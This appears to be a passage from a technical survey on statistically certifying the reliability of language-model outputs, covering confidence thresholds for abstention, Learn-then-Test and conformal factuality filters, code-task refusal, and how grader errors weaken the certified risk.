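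A variant of the method runs fewer test cases. It accepts the programs with the lowest uncertainty as correct without running them, and allows a share ε of these labels to be wrong. This raises the limit from α to α + ε(1 − α). With α = 10% and ε = 10%, the variant avoided 29% of the runs and raised the limit to 19%. The proof assumes that each correct program can fit into the gaps independently and with the same probability. Correct solutions to the same task often share most of their code, so this guarantee is much less secure than the original.

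### When the user needs one answer

None of these guarantees applies to any particular answer in the set. In the Oregon example, a reader who picked one of the eight summaries at random would have had a one in eight chance of getting the acceptable one. Picking the highest-scoring answer may work better, but its error rate is a different risk that the company would have to calibrate separately.

A set is most useful to someone who can check an answer more easily than produce one. A radiologist can compare three draft reports with the X-ray and correct the best one, although reading twenty would probably take longer than writing a new report. A programmer with good test cases can run every candidate, but the system could run those tests itself and return the first program that passes, so the user would never have to see the set. The system could do the same with the syntax check that Kaur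 and colleagues used.

A set of three rivers is little help to someone who asks a trivia question because they don't know the answer. They can learn something from the size of the set, since a large set usually means the model is uncertain. But the guarantee is an average over prompts, so sets with a single answer can be wrong at a higher rate than the limit.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., 2026) describes a system that returns one answer or an abstention instead. A scoring model rates each claim in a draft answer, given the claims before it, and the product of these ratings is the answer's score. The system then samples only from answers whose score reaches a threshold τ. It also gives abstention a small fixed weight, so that it can abstain when good answers are rare. With a weight of 1%, the system abstains about 5% of the time if 20%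 of the model's answers to a prompt reach the threshold, and about 91% of the time if only 0.1% do.

Emmenegger and colleagues decided against fixed sequence testing because each threshold would need its own freshly sampled answers and they saw no clear way to choose the thresholds in advance. Their guarantee holds on average. Its exact form requires the probability that an answer to a given prompt reaches the threshold, which nobody can compute for a real model. They estimate this probability from several draws per prompt and show that the approximation error vanishes as the sample sizes grow.

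On biographies and mathematical problems, they report more useful answers than a method that deletes doubtful claims, with the same statistical guarantee. But their loss counts every abstention as correct, so the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among the answers that users see.

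## Answering only above a confidence threshold

The question-answering system in the running example gives one answer if its confidence is above a threshold and no answer otherwise. Learn-then-Test certifies that threshold. The confidence can come from any scoring rule that was not fitted to the calibration set.

### Common confidence scores

The scores that need the least computation use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens, the words and word pieces it generates one at a time. Two examples are the average log probability per token and the token margin, which is the average gap in log probability between the most likely token and the second most likely. Averaging matters because the total log probability falls with every extra token, which makes long answers look doubtful. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports a mathematics test on which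 right answers had the higher total log probability in only 11% of comparisons with wrong ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Other scores require more runs of the model. For self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times, and the score is the share of samples that match its main answer. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups:

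H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of samples in group j.

If all ten samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If eight are "the Danube" and two are "the Rhine", it is 0.72. If they split evenly among five rivers, it is 2.32. Low entropy means high confidence. A third option, P(True), is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as its next token.

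Agreement among samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in all ten samples and get a perfect agreement score.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared several scores on the same outputs. The figures below are roughly the probability that a score ranks a good output above a bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

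| Score | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Search questions (NQ Open) | Science exams (MMLU-STEM) | Data extraction (JSON) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Token likelihood | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Self-consistency | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Self-consistency was the best score on seven of the eight datasets, but it required ten extra samples per question. Semantic entropy did badly because this version grouped answers by exact wording, so two phrasings of the same answer counted as a disagreement.

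### What a poor score costs

Because the test uses actual errors, a poor confidence score reduces how many answers the company can show but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a model is wrong on 24% of questions and the limit is 10%. If the error rate is 8% in the half with higher scores and 40% in the other half, the company can show the higher-scoring half. With 1,000 graded questions, that half would have about 40 errors in 500 answers and an exact p-value of about 0.08, low enough to pass at δ = 0.10 if no other threshold is tested. If the scores were random, both halves would have error rates of about 24%, and the company could show neither.

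Terven and colleagues show that a better confidence score can improve results without any change to the answering model. They trained a separate selector on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer to a trivia question was right. Compared with the model's own P(True) score, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. These thresholds have no finite-sample guarantee, but a company could certify a threshold on the selector's score with separate graded questions. The gain also depended on the type of question. On NQ Open, with the calibration from TriviaQA, the selector's wrong answers lost more under the study's scoring rule than its right answers gained, so declining every question would have scored better.

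*COIN* applies certified thresholds to question answering. It computes the exact upper bound on the selective error at each threshold and keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit, provided the bounds at all stricter thresholds are too. On a grid fixed in advance, this is fixed sequence testing. Taken literally, the rule would never certify anything, because a threshold that shows only one answer has an upper bound of 95% at δ = 5%, even if that answer is right. The scan has to begin at a threshold that shows more answers, at least 19 for a 15% limit.

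With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA and a 15% error limit, *COIN* kept 85% of the correct answers, while an earlier method, conformal alignment, kept 49%. Hoeffding's looser bound can't have a real advantage over the exact bound, because every threshold that passes with Hoeffding's bound also passes with the exact one. It scored higher with another model and a 25% limit, 92% against 79%, because the measure counted a run as zero whenever the error on the test questions exceeded the limit. The exact bound lets the system operate closer to the limit, so its error exceeded the limit by chance more often.

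### The smallest share a system must decline

Even a perfect score can't avoid abstention if the model makes too many errors. Let μ be the base error rate, the error rate when the system answers everything, and let p be the share of questions it answers. A valid rule has an error rate of at most α among the answered questions. Among the declined ones, the error rate can't exceed 100%. Therefore

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

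Solving for the share declined gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

With μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, the system must decline at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of questions. If the model would get 240 of 1,000 questions wrong, a system with a perfect confidence score would decline 156 of those 240. The remaining 844 answers would include 84 errors, just under 10%. Declining only 155 would leave 85 errors in 845 answers, just over the limit.

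The floor applies to every rule whose true selective error is within the limit, whatever bound, score or calibration set produced it. An unsafe threshold that passes the test by chance may decline fewer questions. A company can compute the floor before calibrating, but it has to estimate μ from graded questions. With 1,000 questions, Kotte's allowance for sampling error lowers the estimated floor by about 4.3 percentage points.

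Most systems will decline much more than the minimum. In the running example, fixed sequence testing from the strictest threshold down certifies 0.7, at which the system declines 40% of questions. Suppose that half of the 100 answers with scores below 0.5 are wrong. The base error rate is then 15.8%, and the minimum share of questions declined is 6.4%. If the observed error rates were exact, a threshold of 0.6 would be safe, and the system would decline 25%. Of the 40 percentage points, about 6 are unavoidable, about 19 come from the score ranking some wrong answers above correct ones, and 15 come from having too few graded answers to certify a looser threshold.

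For losses between 0 and 1, the floor can be far below the fraction of questions the system must decline. If every answer had a loss of 0.24, no selection could bring the average down to 0.10, so the system would have to decline everything, but the formula would still give 15.6%. If the loss can never exceed some M below 1, M replaces the 1 in the denominator and the floor rises.

### How often certification succeeds

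Kotte ran six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. Three datasets involved finding names in text, two had factual questions, two had exam questions, and one involved extracting data into JSON. The models, datasets and scores gave 179 combinations, which made 716 configurations to certify at four limits from 5% to 20%.

Kotte uses fixed sequence testing at δ = 0.10 but calls it conformal risk control. The testing starts from the strictest threshold that lets through at least 20 calibration outputs. Because the procedure is fixed sequence testing, its guarantee holds with high probability and not just on average.

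Of the 716 configurations, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, the empirical Bernstein bound 72 and a betting test 80. Every configuration that passed with Hoeffding's bound also passed with Bernstein's, and every one that passed with Bernstein's also passed with betting. In the main run, none of the certified thresholds exceeded its limit on the test data. Over five random splits of the data, one configuration exceeded its limit once, under all three methods.

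The certified configurations were mostly easy. Of the 716 configurations, 88 had losses that varied little, and betting certified 72 of these but only 8 of the other 628. JSON extraction, where the average loss was about 3%, was the only task that passed at every model size with a 10% limit. Its documents followed templates, which probably made it easier than extraction from real documents.

At looser limits, the order of the bounds changed:

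| Limit | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| 30% | 179 | 42 | 35 | 41 |
| 40% | 179 | 57 | 48 | 55 |

Kotte attributes the reversal to the empirical Bernstein bound's extra term, which is large in small samples. At looser limits, the thresholds that pass often let through only a few outputs, and their losses vary widely, so using the variance tightens the bound too little to offset the extra term.

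The starting point of the scan also matters. The table below gives the smallest number of perfect outputs that can pass each test, using the constants in these experiments:

| Limit | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 71 | 49 | 22 |
| 20% | 38 | 36 | 26 | 11 |
| 30% | 17 | 25 | 18 | 7 |

If a score takes many different values, the strictest threshold tested may let through only slightly more than 20 outputs. At a 10% limit, such a threshold can't pass with any of the three bounds, even if every output is perfect, and the scan stops before testing any others. At 30%, a threshold that lets through 20 outputs can pass with Hoeffding's bound or betting, but not with Bernstein's. The low counts at strict limits are therefore partly due to where the scan began. A user could avoid this by starting at a threshold that lets through a few hundred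 outputs.

The choice of bounds also lowered the number of certified configurations. As a check, Kotte tried the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value that Learn-then-Test normally uses. It certified 479 configurations over the five splits, compared with 409 for betting, and six of the 479 exceeded their limits on test data, a rate well below δ. The exact binomial test would probably have certified even more for the question-answering and exam tasks, where every output is right or wrong.

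Thresholds tuned on the calibration data without a guarantee exceeded a 10% limit in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, depending on the score, and declined about 85% of inputs on average. Certified thresholds declined 7.5% of inputs on average, but that average covers only the settings that passed, so it is weak evidence of which approach answers more inputs.

### What stronger models change

A stronger model has a lower μ, and the formula for the floor stays the same. Kotte's smallest and largest models from the Qwen2.5 family show the effect at a 10% limit:

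| Task | Base error, 3B model | Floor | Base error, 72B model | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text (CoNLL) | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% |
| Search questions (NQ Open) | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Science exams (MMLU-STEM) | 53% | 47.8% | 28% | 20.0% |
| Humanities exams (MMLU) | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% |

(For names in text, the loss is a graded score, so "base error" means the average loss.)

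When μ is below α, the floor is zero, and the system may be able to answer everything. The 72B model's average loss on news text was 24%. With a 25% limit, the betting method certified a threshold for this model, and with a 30% limit, the system no longer declined any test inputs.

These models date from 2024. Current ones make far fewer errors on the same questions, so many of the failures at a 10% limit would probably disappear. But a company with a better model may want a stricter limit. If the model is wrong on 5% of questions, the floor is zero at a 10% limit but 4% at a 1% limit. The remaining errors may also be harder to detect, particularly if the model makes them consistently.

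### Refusing programming tasks

A program offers a way to measure agreement that ordinary text lacks, because the system can run it. CodeRefuser, the method in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses this to decide whether a model should attempt a programming task:

1. The model writes 64 programs for the task and 64 test inputs.
2. The system drops tests on which too many programs crash or the outputs disagree too widely.
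3. It runs the programs on the remaining tests and groups those that give identical outputs.
4. It accepts the task if the largest group contains a high enough share of the programs, and refuses otherwise. (Another version uses the semantic entropy of the groups.)

The second step is necessary because the model also writes invalid tests. For example, three correct programs for Fibonacci numbers may treat a negative input differently: one reports an error, one returns 0 and one never finishes. Without the filter, the system would put them in different groups and might refuse a task it had already solved.

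A setting consists of three thresholds for the test filter and one for the group size. Zhou and colleagues calibrate it with Learn-then-Test on tasks that have trusted tests. For an accepted task, the loss is the probability that k randomly chosen programs all fail, with k = 3 by default. If c of n programs are correct, this is

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With 16 correct programs out of 64, for example, the loss is about 42%. A refused task has a loss of 0.

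CodeRefuser kept the risk below the limit of α = 0.2 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the Python tasks in MBPP, while refusing 30% of them. A score based on perplexity, which uses only token probabilities, also met the limit but refused over 80%. CodeRefuser was also better at identifying which tasks to refuse. On HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, 73% of the tasks it refused had more than a 20% chance that three attempts would all fail, compared with 22% of those refused using perplexity.

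Refused tasks count as zero loss, so the formula limits accepted failures as a share of all tasks, not as a share of accepted tasks (the selective error). If the risk were exactly 20% and the system refused 30% of tasks, the selective error would be 0.20/0.70, or almost 29%.

Under this definition, even refusing tasks at random lowers the risk, which makes the perplexity result puzzling. Even if the model failed on half of the MBPP tasks, refusing 60% of them at random would reduce the risk to 20%. Perplexity would have to rank tasks worse than chance to require refusing more than 80%. The experiment may instead have measured the failure rate among accepted tasks only, which is how Zhou and colleagues describe the guarantee in words. In that case, the 30% refusal rate is a stronger result than it would be under the formula.

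They also check the guarantee in a misleading way, by showing that more than 90% of the individual risks lie below the limit. The δ of 0.1 bounds the probability of drawing a calibration set for which the guarantee fails, not the fraction of tasks whose risk exceeds the limit. Learn-then-Test limits the average risk over tasks, so an accepted task can still have a high chance of failure.

### Reasoning within a token budget

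Chen and Li study models that must solve math problems within a fixed number of tokens. Such a model often runs out of tokens before it answers. If the system stops the reasoning early and makes the model answer, it solves more problems but also gives more wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B with about 4,000 tokens, this raised right answers from 7.6% to 28.6% of problems on one benchmark, and wrong answers from 0.4% to 10.6%.

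The Tail-CRC method first trains the model to finish within the budget, rewarding only correct answers. It then leaves the model unchanged and calibrates a threshold on a confidence score, which is the average negative log probability of the least probable tenth of the tokens in the final explanation and answer. The score requires no extra samples. It performed about as well as an average over all tokens, with each doing better in 18 of 36 comparisons.

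The threshold comes from conformal risk control, and the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all problems, averaged over calibration sets. This differs in two ways from the usual Learn-then-Test guarantee on selective error. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% limit, the threshold may let through at most 18 wrong answers. On problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, the trained 8B model gave these results:

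| Token budget | Filter | Right answers, of all problems | Wrong answers, of all problems | Error among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | none | 29.3% | 30.3% | 51% |
| 4,000 | Tail-CRC | 16.7% | 5.8% | 26% |
| 8,000 | none | 38.8% | 41.8% | 52% |
| 8,000 | Tail-CRC | 18.0% | 6.5% | 27% |

Wrong answers stayed within the limit of 6.5% of all problems, but about a quarter of the answers shown were wrong. That may be acceptable to an organisation that counts its total errors and passes withheld problems to a person. A student who sees only the answer would care more about the error rate among the answers shown, given in the last column. The guarantee holds only on average, so individual results can exceed the limit, as 8 of 36 settings did on test data.

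Chen and Li also tried to certify the selective error with Learn-then-Test, using ten thresholds and dividing δ = 0.10 equally among them. At a 10% limit, certifying a threshold then requires at least 44 shown answers, even if all are right. They tested 72 combinations of model, token budget and limit on each benchmark, with limits from 10% to 30%. On DAPO, the benchmark that also supplied the training problems, 49 passed. On Omni-MATH only 3 did, all at the 30% limit. Much of the difficulty is that 51% of completed answers were wrong, so even with a perfect confidence score, 45% of them would have to be withheld to reach 10%.

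### Questions that have no answer

A confidence score can also miss errors in the question. If someone asks why a historical figure made a decision they never made, a fluent reply would repeat the false premise. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the usual scores detect such cases. On SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, classifiers based on token probabilities ranked the two kinds correctly only 54% to 67% of the time. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations reached 97% to 99%.

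Much of that difference came from the benchmark, since a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 87%. On real questions from Reddit, some with false premises, the internal classifiers fell to 69% to 73%. Token probabilities were close to chance, at 50% to 58%.

Wagner uses two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right. Exact binomial bounds certify a separate limit for each kind of error. The limits were 15% for answering unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers, with δ = 0.10. The 50% limit is very loose because the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds kept 75% of the correct answers, while a single confidence threshold kept 31%. A learned combination of both signals kept 81%, but it no longer showed which of the two risks had caused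 a refusal.

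## Removing unreliable statements from a long answer

A long answer can contain an error even when most of its statements are right. If an answer makes ten statements and each is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, then about 18% of such answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰) contain an error. In most of these, the other nine statements are right. A system that can only show or withhold the whole answer has to withhold those nine to avoid showing the wrong one. Several methods instead split the answer into statements, score each one, and delete those that score below a threshold.

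An invented answer about Vienna might receive these scores:

| Statement | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna is the capital of Austria | 0.98 | yes |
| The Danube flows through it | 0.95 | yes |
| It has about two million inhabitants | 0.80 | yes |
| It hosted a peace congress in 1814–15 | 0.75 | yes |
| It hosted the 1964 Summer Olympics | 0.60 | no |
| Its underground opened in 1978 | 0.45 | yes |

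A threshold of 0.7 removes both the error about the Olympics and the correct statement about the underground. A threshold of 0.5 removes only the correct statement.

### Certifying that every kept sentence is right

Quach and colleagues add such a filter to their answer sampler and call it component selection. It splits every answer in the sampled set into sentences and keeps those whose confidence score is at least γ. The loss is 1 if any kept sentence is wrong and 0 otherwise. For the Vienna answer, it is 1 at thresholds up to 0.60 and 0 above that. The guarantee is

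P( P(every kept sentence is correct | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Learn-then-Test certifies the filter's threshold γ with an exact binomial p-value, computed from the number of calibration prompts whose filtered answers still contain a wrong sentence. Among the certified thresholds, Quach and colleagues choose the one that keeps the most sentences on average. Raising γ never lets more wrong sentences through, so fixed sequence testing from the strictest threshold down suits this filter.

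The filter is calibrated on all 20 answers that the sampler may draw, not on the smaller set that the sampler returns. A filter that leaves no wrong sentence in the 20 answers leaves none in any selection from them, so the user can calibrate it without knowing the sampler's thresholds. However, a wrong sentence left in any of the 20 answers counts as a failure, even if the user would have seen only three of them. A company that shows a single answer should calibrate on that answer alone, which would let it keep more text.

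This guarantee and the one for the sampled set can each fail, meaning that the chosen thresholds are unsafe, for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. In the worst case, they fail on different calibration sets, so the chance that at least one fails can reach 2δ. With δ = 0.05, both hold with probability at least 90%. The bound is 2δ rather than δ because the user certifies the sampler and the filter separately. The user could instead test complete combinations of sampler and filter thresholds, keeping the larger p-value for each combination. Both limits would then hold together at level δ, but there would be many more combinations to test.

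Quach and colleagues tested the filter on X-ray reports and news summaries, using two confidence scores. The first was the probability that the generating model had assigned to the sentence. This probability depends on the preceding text, so a correct sentence may score poorly because it follows a wrong one. The second came from a separate classifier that scored each sentence on its own. At the same risk limit, the filter kept more sentences and covered more of the human reference text when it used the classifier's scores.

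A later comparison, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also favours specialised scorers. The researchers gave the scorers a reference text to check claims against. On biographies, a 184-million-parameter model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim did at least as well as much larger language models that rated their own confidence. They estimated that it needed about a thirtieth as much computation per call as gpt-oss-20b.

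The paper's X-ray examples show both the benefit and the limits of the filter. One generated report placed a scar in the right lung instead of the left, and the filter removed that sentence. It kept "AP and lateral views of the chest", which is correct but only describes how the images were taken. For a patient with an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, no sentence reached the threshold, although two of the draft reports described both findings correctly.

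### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, also require every kept claim to be correct, but they set the threshold by split conformal prediction. For each calibration question, they find the lowest cut-off at and above which no false claim survives. For the Vienna answer, this is just above 0.60. They then rank these cut-offs and use the standard conformal quantile as the threshold for new answers. The probability that a filtered answer contains no false claim is at least 1 − α, on average over calibration sets.

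With 25 calibration questions and a 20% limit, the threshold is the 21st smallest cut-off, so up to four calibration answers may still contain a false claim. Learn-then-Test with δ = 0.10 would allow at most two. A company with one fixed calibration set could use it to certify the same filter, but would lose more text.

In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the remaining claims into prose. The best score came from five further answers to the same question and measured how consistently they supported a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims in 50 answers per dataset by hand, with these approximate results:

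| Questions | Answers with no false claim, unfiltered | Filtered | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | half |
| Search questions (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The filter helped the biographies most, but it also deleted the most text from them. Most lost about half their claims, and a few lost everything. The biography of one high jumper became a recommendation to use a search engine. (GPT-4 wrote these answers in the winter of 2023–24, and a current model would probably make fewer errors and lose less text.)

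Over 1,000 random splits into 25 calibration and 25 test questions, the share of answers without a false claim had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Part of this variation comes from the small test sets, but a user who calibrates once on so few questions can't expect to be close to the target.

A single threshold for all prompts may delete more than necessary from answers to easy prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) therefore trains a model to predict a suitable threshold from the prompt, then calibrates the predictions on separate data. The method still requires every kept claim to be correct.

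### Keeping a step only with the steps it rests on

Steps in a proof usually can't stand alone the way claims in a biography often can. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about points on a line. The ordinary filter deleted a step that derived a second expression for the slope but kept the next step, which set the two expressions equal. Every remaining step was true, but the argument no longer made sense.

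They therefore require coherent factuality, which means that each step must follow from the steps before it, the problem itself and accepted background knowledge. Their method has three stages:

1. GPT-4o draws a graph with arrows from each step to the steps that rest on it.
2. The filter deletes every step whose risk score is too high, and then every step that rests directly or indirectly on a deleted one.
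3. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold as before, except that a filtered solution now counts as correct only if it is coherent.

On problems from MATH, the method made 90% of solutions coherent and correct while keeping close to 80% of the steps. At 85%, it kept nearly 90% of the steps. The ordinary filter missed the target when solutions had to be coherent as well as correct.

Coherent text is also easier to build on. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked the model to complete its own filtered solutions, the error rate fell further than it did with the ordinary filter. Without any filtering, it was 28%:

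| Limit α | Error after coherent filtering | Error after ordinary filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14% | 18.8% |

Before this completion step, error-free solutions often ended before reaching the final answer. At a 10% limit, only 64% of them contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

The guarantee holds even with a poor graph if people judge the filtered solutions directly. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used labels that take less work, in which annotators judge each step assuming that the steps it depends on are true. The quality of these labels depends on the graph, and GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions. For biographies, it produced nonsensical graphs, some with circular support between claims.

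### What deletion can hide

An empty answer contains no false statement, so a filter that deletes everything meets any limit on the share of answers with false statements. Empty answers also lower this share for filters that delete less. If a filter empties 30% of answers and 10% of all answers still contain a false statement, then about 14% of the non-empty answers contain one. Learn-then-Test can limit this last rate by counting only non-empty answers, just as it counts only answered questions for the selective error.

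Chen and colleagues measured how often the filter leaves any text, how often the remaining text is free of errors, and whether it is enough to answer the question. They found that many outputs were empty or uninformative at strict limits, even though the model had received a reference text with the necessary information.

The filters also depended heavily on suitable calibration data. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on GPT-4's claims and then filtered claims from the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

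Emmenegger and colleagues tested Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on Llama-3.3-70B. In mathematics, the filter very often left solutions incomplete once the target for error-free answers reached 60%. Emmenegger and colleagues' own method, which samples high-scoring answers or abstains, did better on these problems. On biographies, the filter received higher average ratings from an AI judge when abstentions were counted, because the judge preferred a shortened biography to a refusal. Which method is more useful depends on whether a partial answer helps the user.

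Filtering can also leave an answer that is true but misleading because of what was removed. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter left only two sentences about a blues guitarist. Both were true, but the warning about the shared name was gone, so someone looking for the American football player would get the wrong biography. In medical advice, the deleted claim might be that a drug is unsafe during pregnancy. The loss is still zero in such cases, because it depends only on whether the remaining statements are true. The grader would have to judge the filtered answer as a whole to catch these omissions.

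The models that split the answer and merge the remaining claims can also make mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that merging neither adds nor removes a claim. In one of their examples, the filter deleted the statement that a para-athlete had had polio, but the merged text still said that he pursued sport "despite his condition". A merging model could also invent a link between two claims, and the filter would never have scored that link. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the prose so that users can check it. Splitting the text into sentences and deleting whole ones needs no merging model, but it removes true details along with false ones. Either way, the user must keep the same splitter after calibration, since a different one could produce different statements with different scores.

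### No false statements or few

Limiting the share of answers that contain any false statement is difficult when answers are long. With the 2% error rate from the beginning of this section, the chance of at least one error rises from 18% for ten statements to 45% for thirty. Lowering that chance to 10% for ten statements would require an error rate of about 1% per statement. The expected share of false statements is easier to limit because it stays at 2% at any length.

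Mohri and Hashimoto offer a compromise, which requires that in most answers at least a chosen share of the claims be correct. They found only small gains from this relaxation. For ten independent statements, the possible targets compare as follows:

| What the user limits | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of answers with any false statement | 18.3% |
| Share of answers with more than one false statement | 1.6% |
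| Expected share of false statements | 2.0% |

The expected share of false statements doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.4, one of the six statements left in the Vienna answer is false, or 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 deletes the true statement about the underground, and the share rises to 20%. Conformal risk control in its original form requires monotonicity, so it can't be used here, but Learn-then-Test can.

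*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test to limit this share in image descriptions. It scores each claim by the probability that the model answers "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the claim is true of the image. It uses 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. At α = δ = 0.10, testing each threshold separately with Hoeffding's bound and correcting for the number of tests supports a limit of only 17%.

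With that correction, certifying a true 10% limit would require an observed share more than 12 percentage points below the limit, which is impossible. Fixed sequence testing, starting from the strictest threshold, would allow an observed share of up to 4.6% if no stricter threshold failed first. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also take their candidate thresholds from the calibration scores, but the correction assumes a list fixed in advance.

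The loss is zero for an empty answer, so if the filter emptied half of the answers, the average share of false claims in the rest could be as high as 34%.

If an average guarantee is enough, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative in *Conformal Policy Control*. Their method starts at the strictest threshold and relaxes it only as long as the average loss on the calibration set stays within the limit. The guarantee holds only if replacing one calibration example has little effect on the result. On medical questions, they report that the method controls the share of false claims more tightly than existing methods and keeps more true claims.

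The choice between the targets depends on how much harm a single false statement can do. For dosage instructions, one may be enough to cause harm, so the limit should apply to answers with any false statement. For a long overview whose claims the reader will check, limiting the expected share of false statements is more practical. However, this share doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A share of 2% could mean one false statement in every fifth ten-statement answer, or one answer in fifty that is entirely false. A user who cares about both targets can set two limits, for example 3% for the expected share and 25% for answers with any false statement, and certify only thresholds that pass both tests.

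## How answers are graded, and what grading errors do to the guarantee

Learn-then-Test computes its p-values from grades, so the risk it certifies is the error rate according to the grader. If the grader accepts a wrong answer, the test counts that answer as right. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the graded error rate more precise. Quach and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of answers that the admission function accepts, and those answers may not be correct.

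### What each kind of grader misses

For multiple-choice questions, the grade is almost always right. Open-ended text is harder, and each common grader makes its own kind of mistake:

| Grader | Wrong answers it may pass | Right answers it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | those that repeat an error in the reference | other wordings and fuller answers |
| Word overlap with a reference | those that differ in one decisive word | paraphrases |
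| Auxiliary classifier | errors that its labels don't cover | answers it labels wrongly |
| Program tests | programs that fail only on untested inputs | programs with an unexpected output format |
| Another language model | plausible errors, especially ones it would make itself | facts it doesn't know |
| People | errors outside their expertise or slow to check | answers that contradict their own mistaken beliefs |

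Grading by word overlap can pass a wrong answer and fail a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The scan shows no sign of cancer". The answer "The scan shows a sign of cancer" shares six of its seven words with the reference in the same order, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.86, well above the 0.35 cut-off that Quach and colleagues used for news summaries. The answer "There is nothing malignant in these images" is correct but scores zero.

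The labels for X-ray reports record whether a finding is present but not which side of the chest it is on, so a report that puts a scar in the wrong lung can be graded as correct.

A language model can grade an answer by its meaning, but it may make the same factual errors as the model it grades. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), Qwen3-8B was asked which North African country's flag is just green, and it answered Chad instead of the reference answer, Libya. The larger Qwen3-14B, judging without the reference answer, accepted this with the explanation that Chad's flag is a solid green rectangle.

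The choice of grader can decide whether a system passes at all. Badshah and colleagues calibrated a threshold above which Qwen3-14B's verdicts on answers should be wrong at most 20% of the time. On search questions from NQ-Open, Qwen3-14B could give a verdict on 11% of answers when exact match was the grader, none when word overlap was, and 81% when another language model was. They attribute the gap to correct answers that exact match and word overlap marked wrong. That probably explains most of it, but the grading model was also from the Qwen family, so shared mistakes may have raised its agreement with Qwen3-14B too. Human grades would be needed to separate the two explanations.

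### From the graded risk to the true risk

Let R be the true error rate among the answers the system shows. The grader passes a share m of the wrong answers and fails a share f of the right ones. The graded error rate G then has two parts, the wrong answers that the grader catches and the right answers that it fails:

G = R(1 − m) + (1 − R)f = f + R(1 − m − f).

If m + f is below 1, solving for R shows that a certified limit G ≤ α allows a true risk of up to

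R ≤ (α − f) / (1 − m − f).

(At m + f = 1, the grader fails right and wrong answers equally often, and the grades contain no information.) For a graded limit of 5%, the formula gives:

| Wrong answers passed (m) | Right answers failed (f) | Highest true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 2% | 6.25% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% |

Grading wrong answers as right (at rate m) weakens the guarantee, while grading right answers as wrong (at rate f) strengthens it. A small f can offset a much larger m, because most of the answers shown are right. The true risk stays within α whenever f is at least αm/(1 − α). For α = 5% and m = 20%, that is only about 1%. But a higher f also makes the limit harder to meet. When f equals α, even a system that makes no mistakes has a graded error rate of α.

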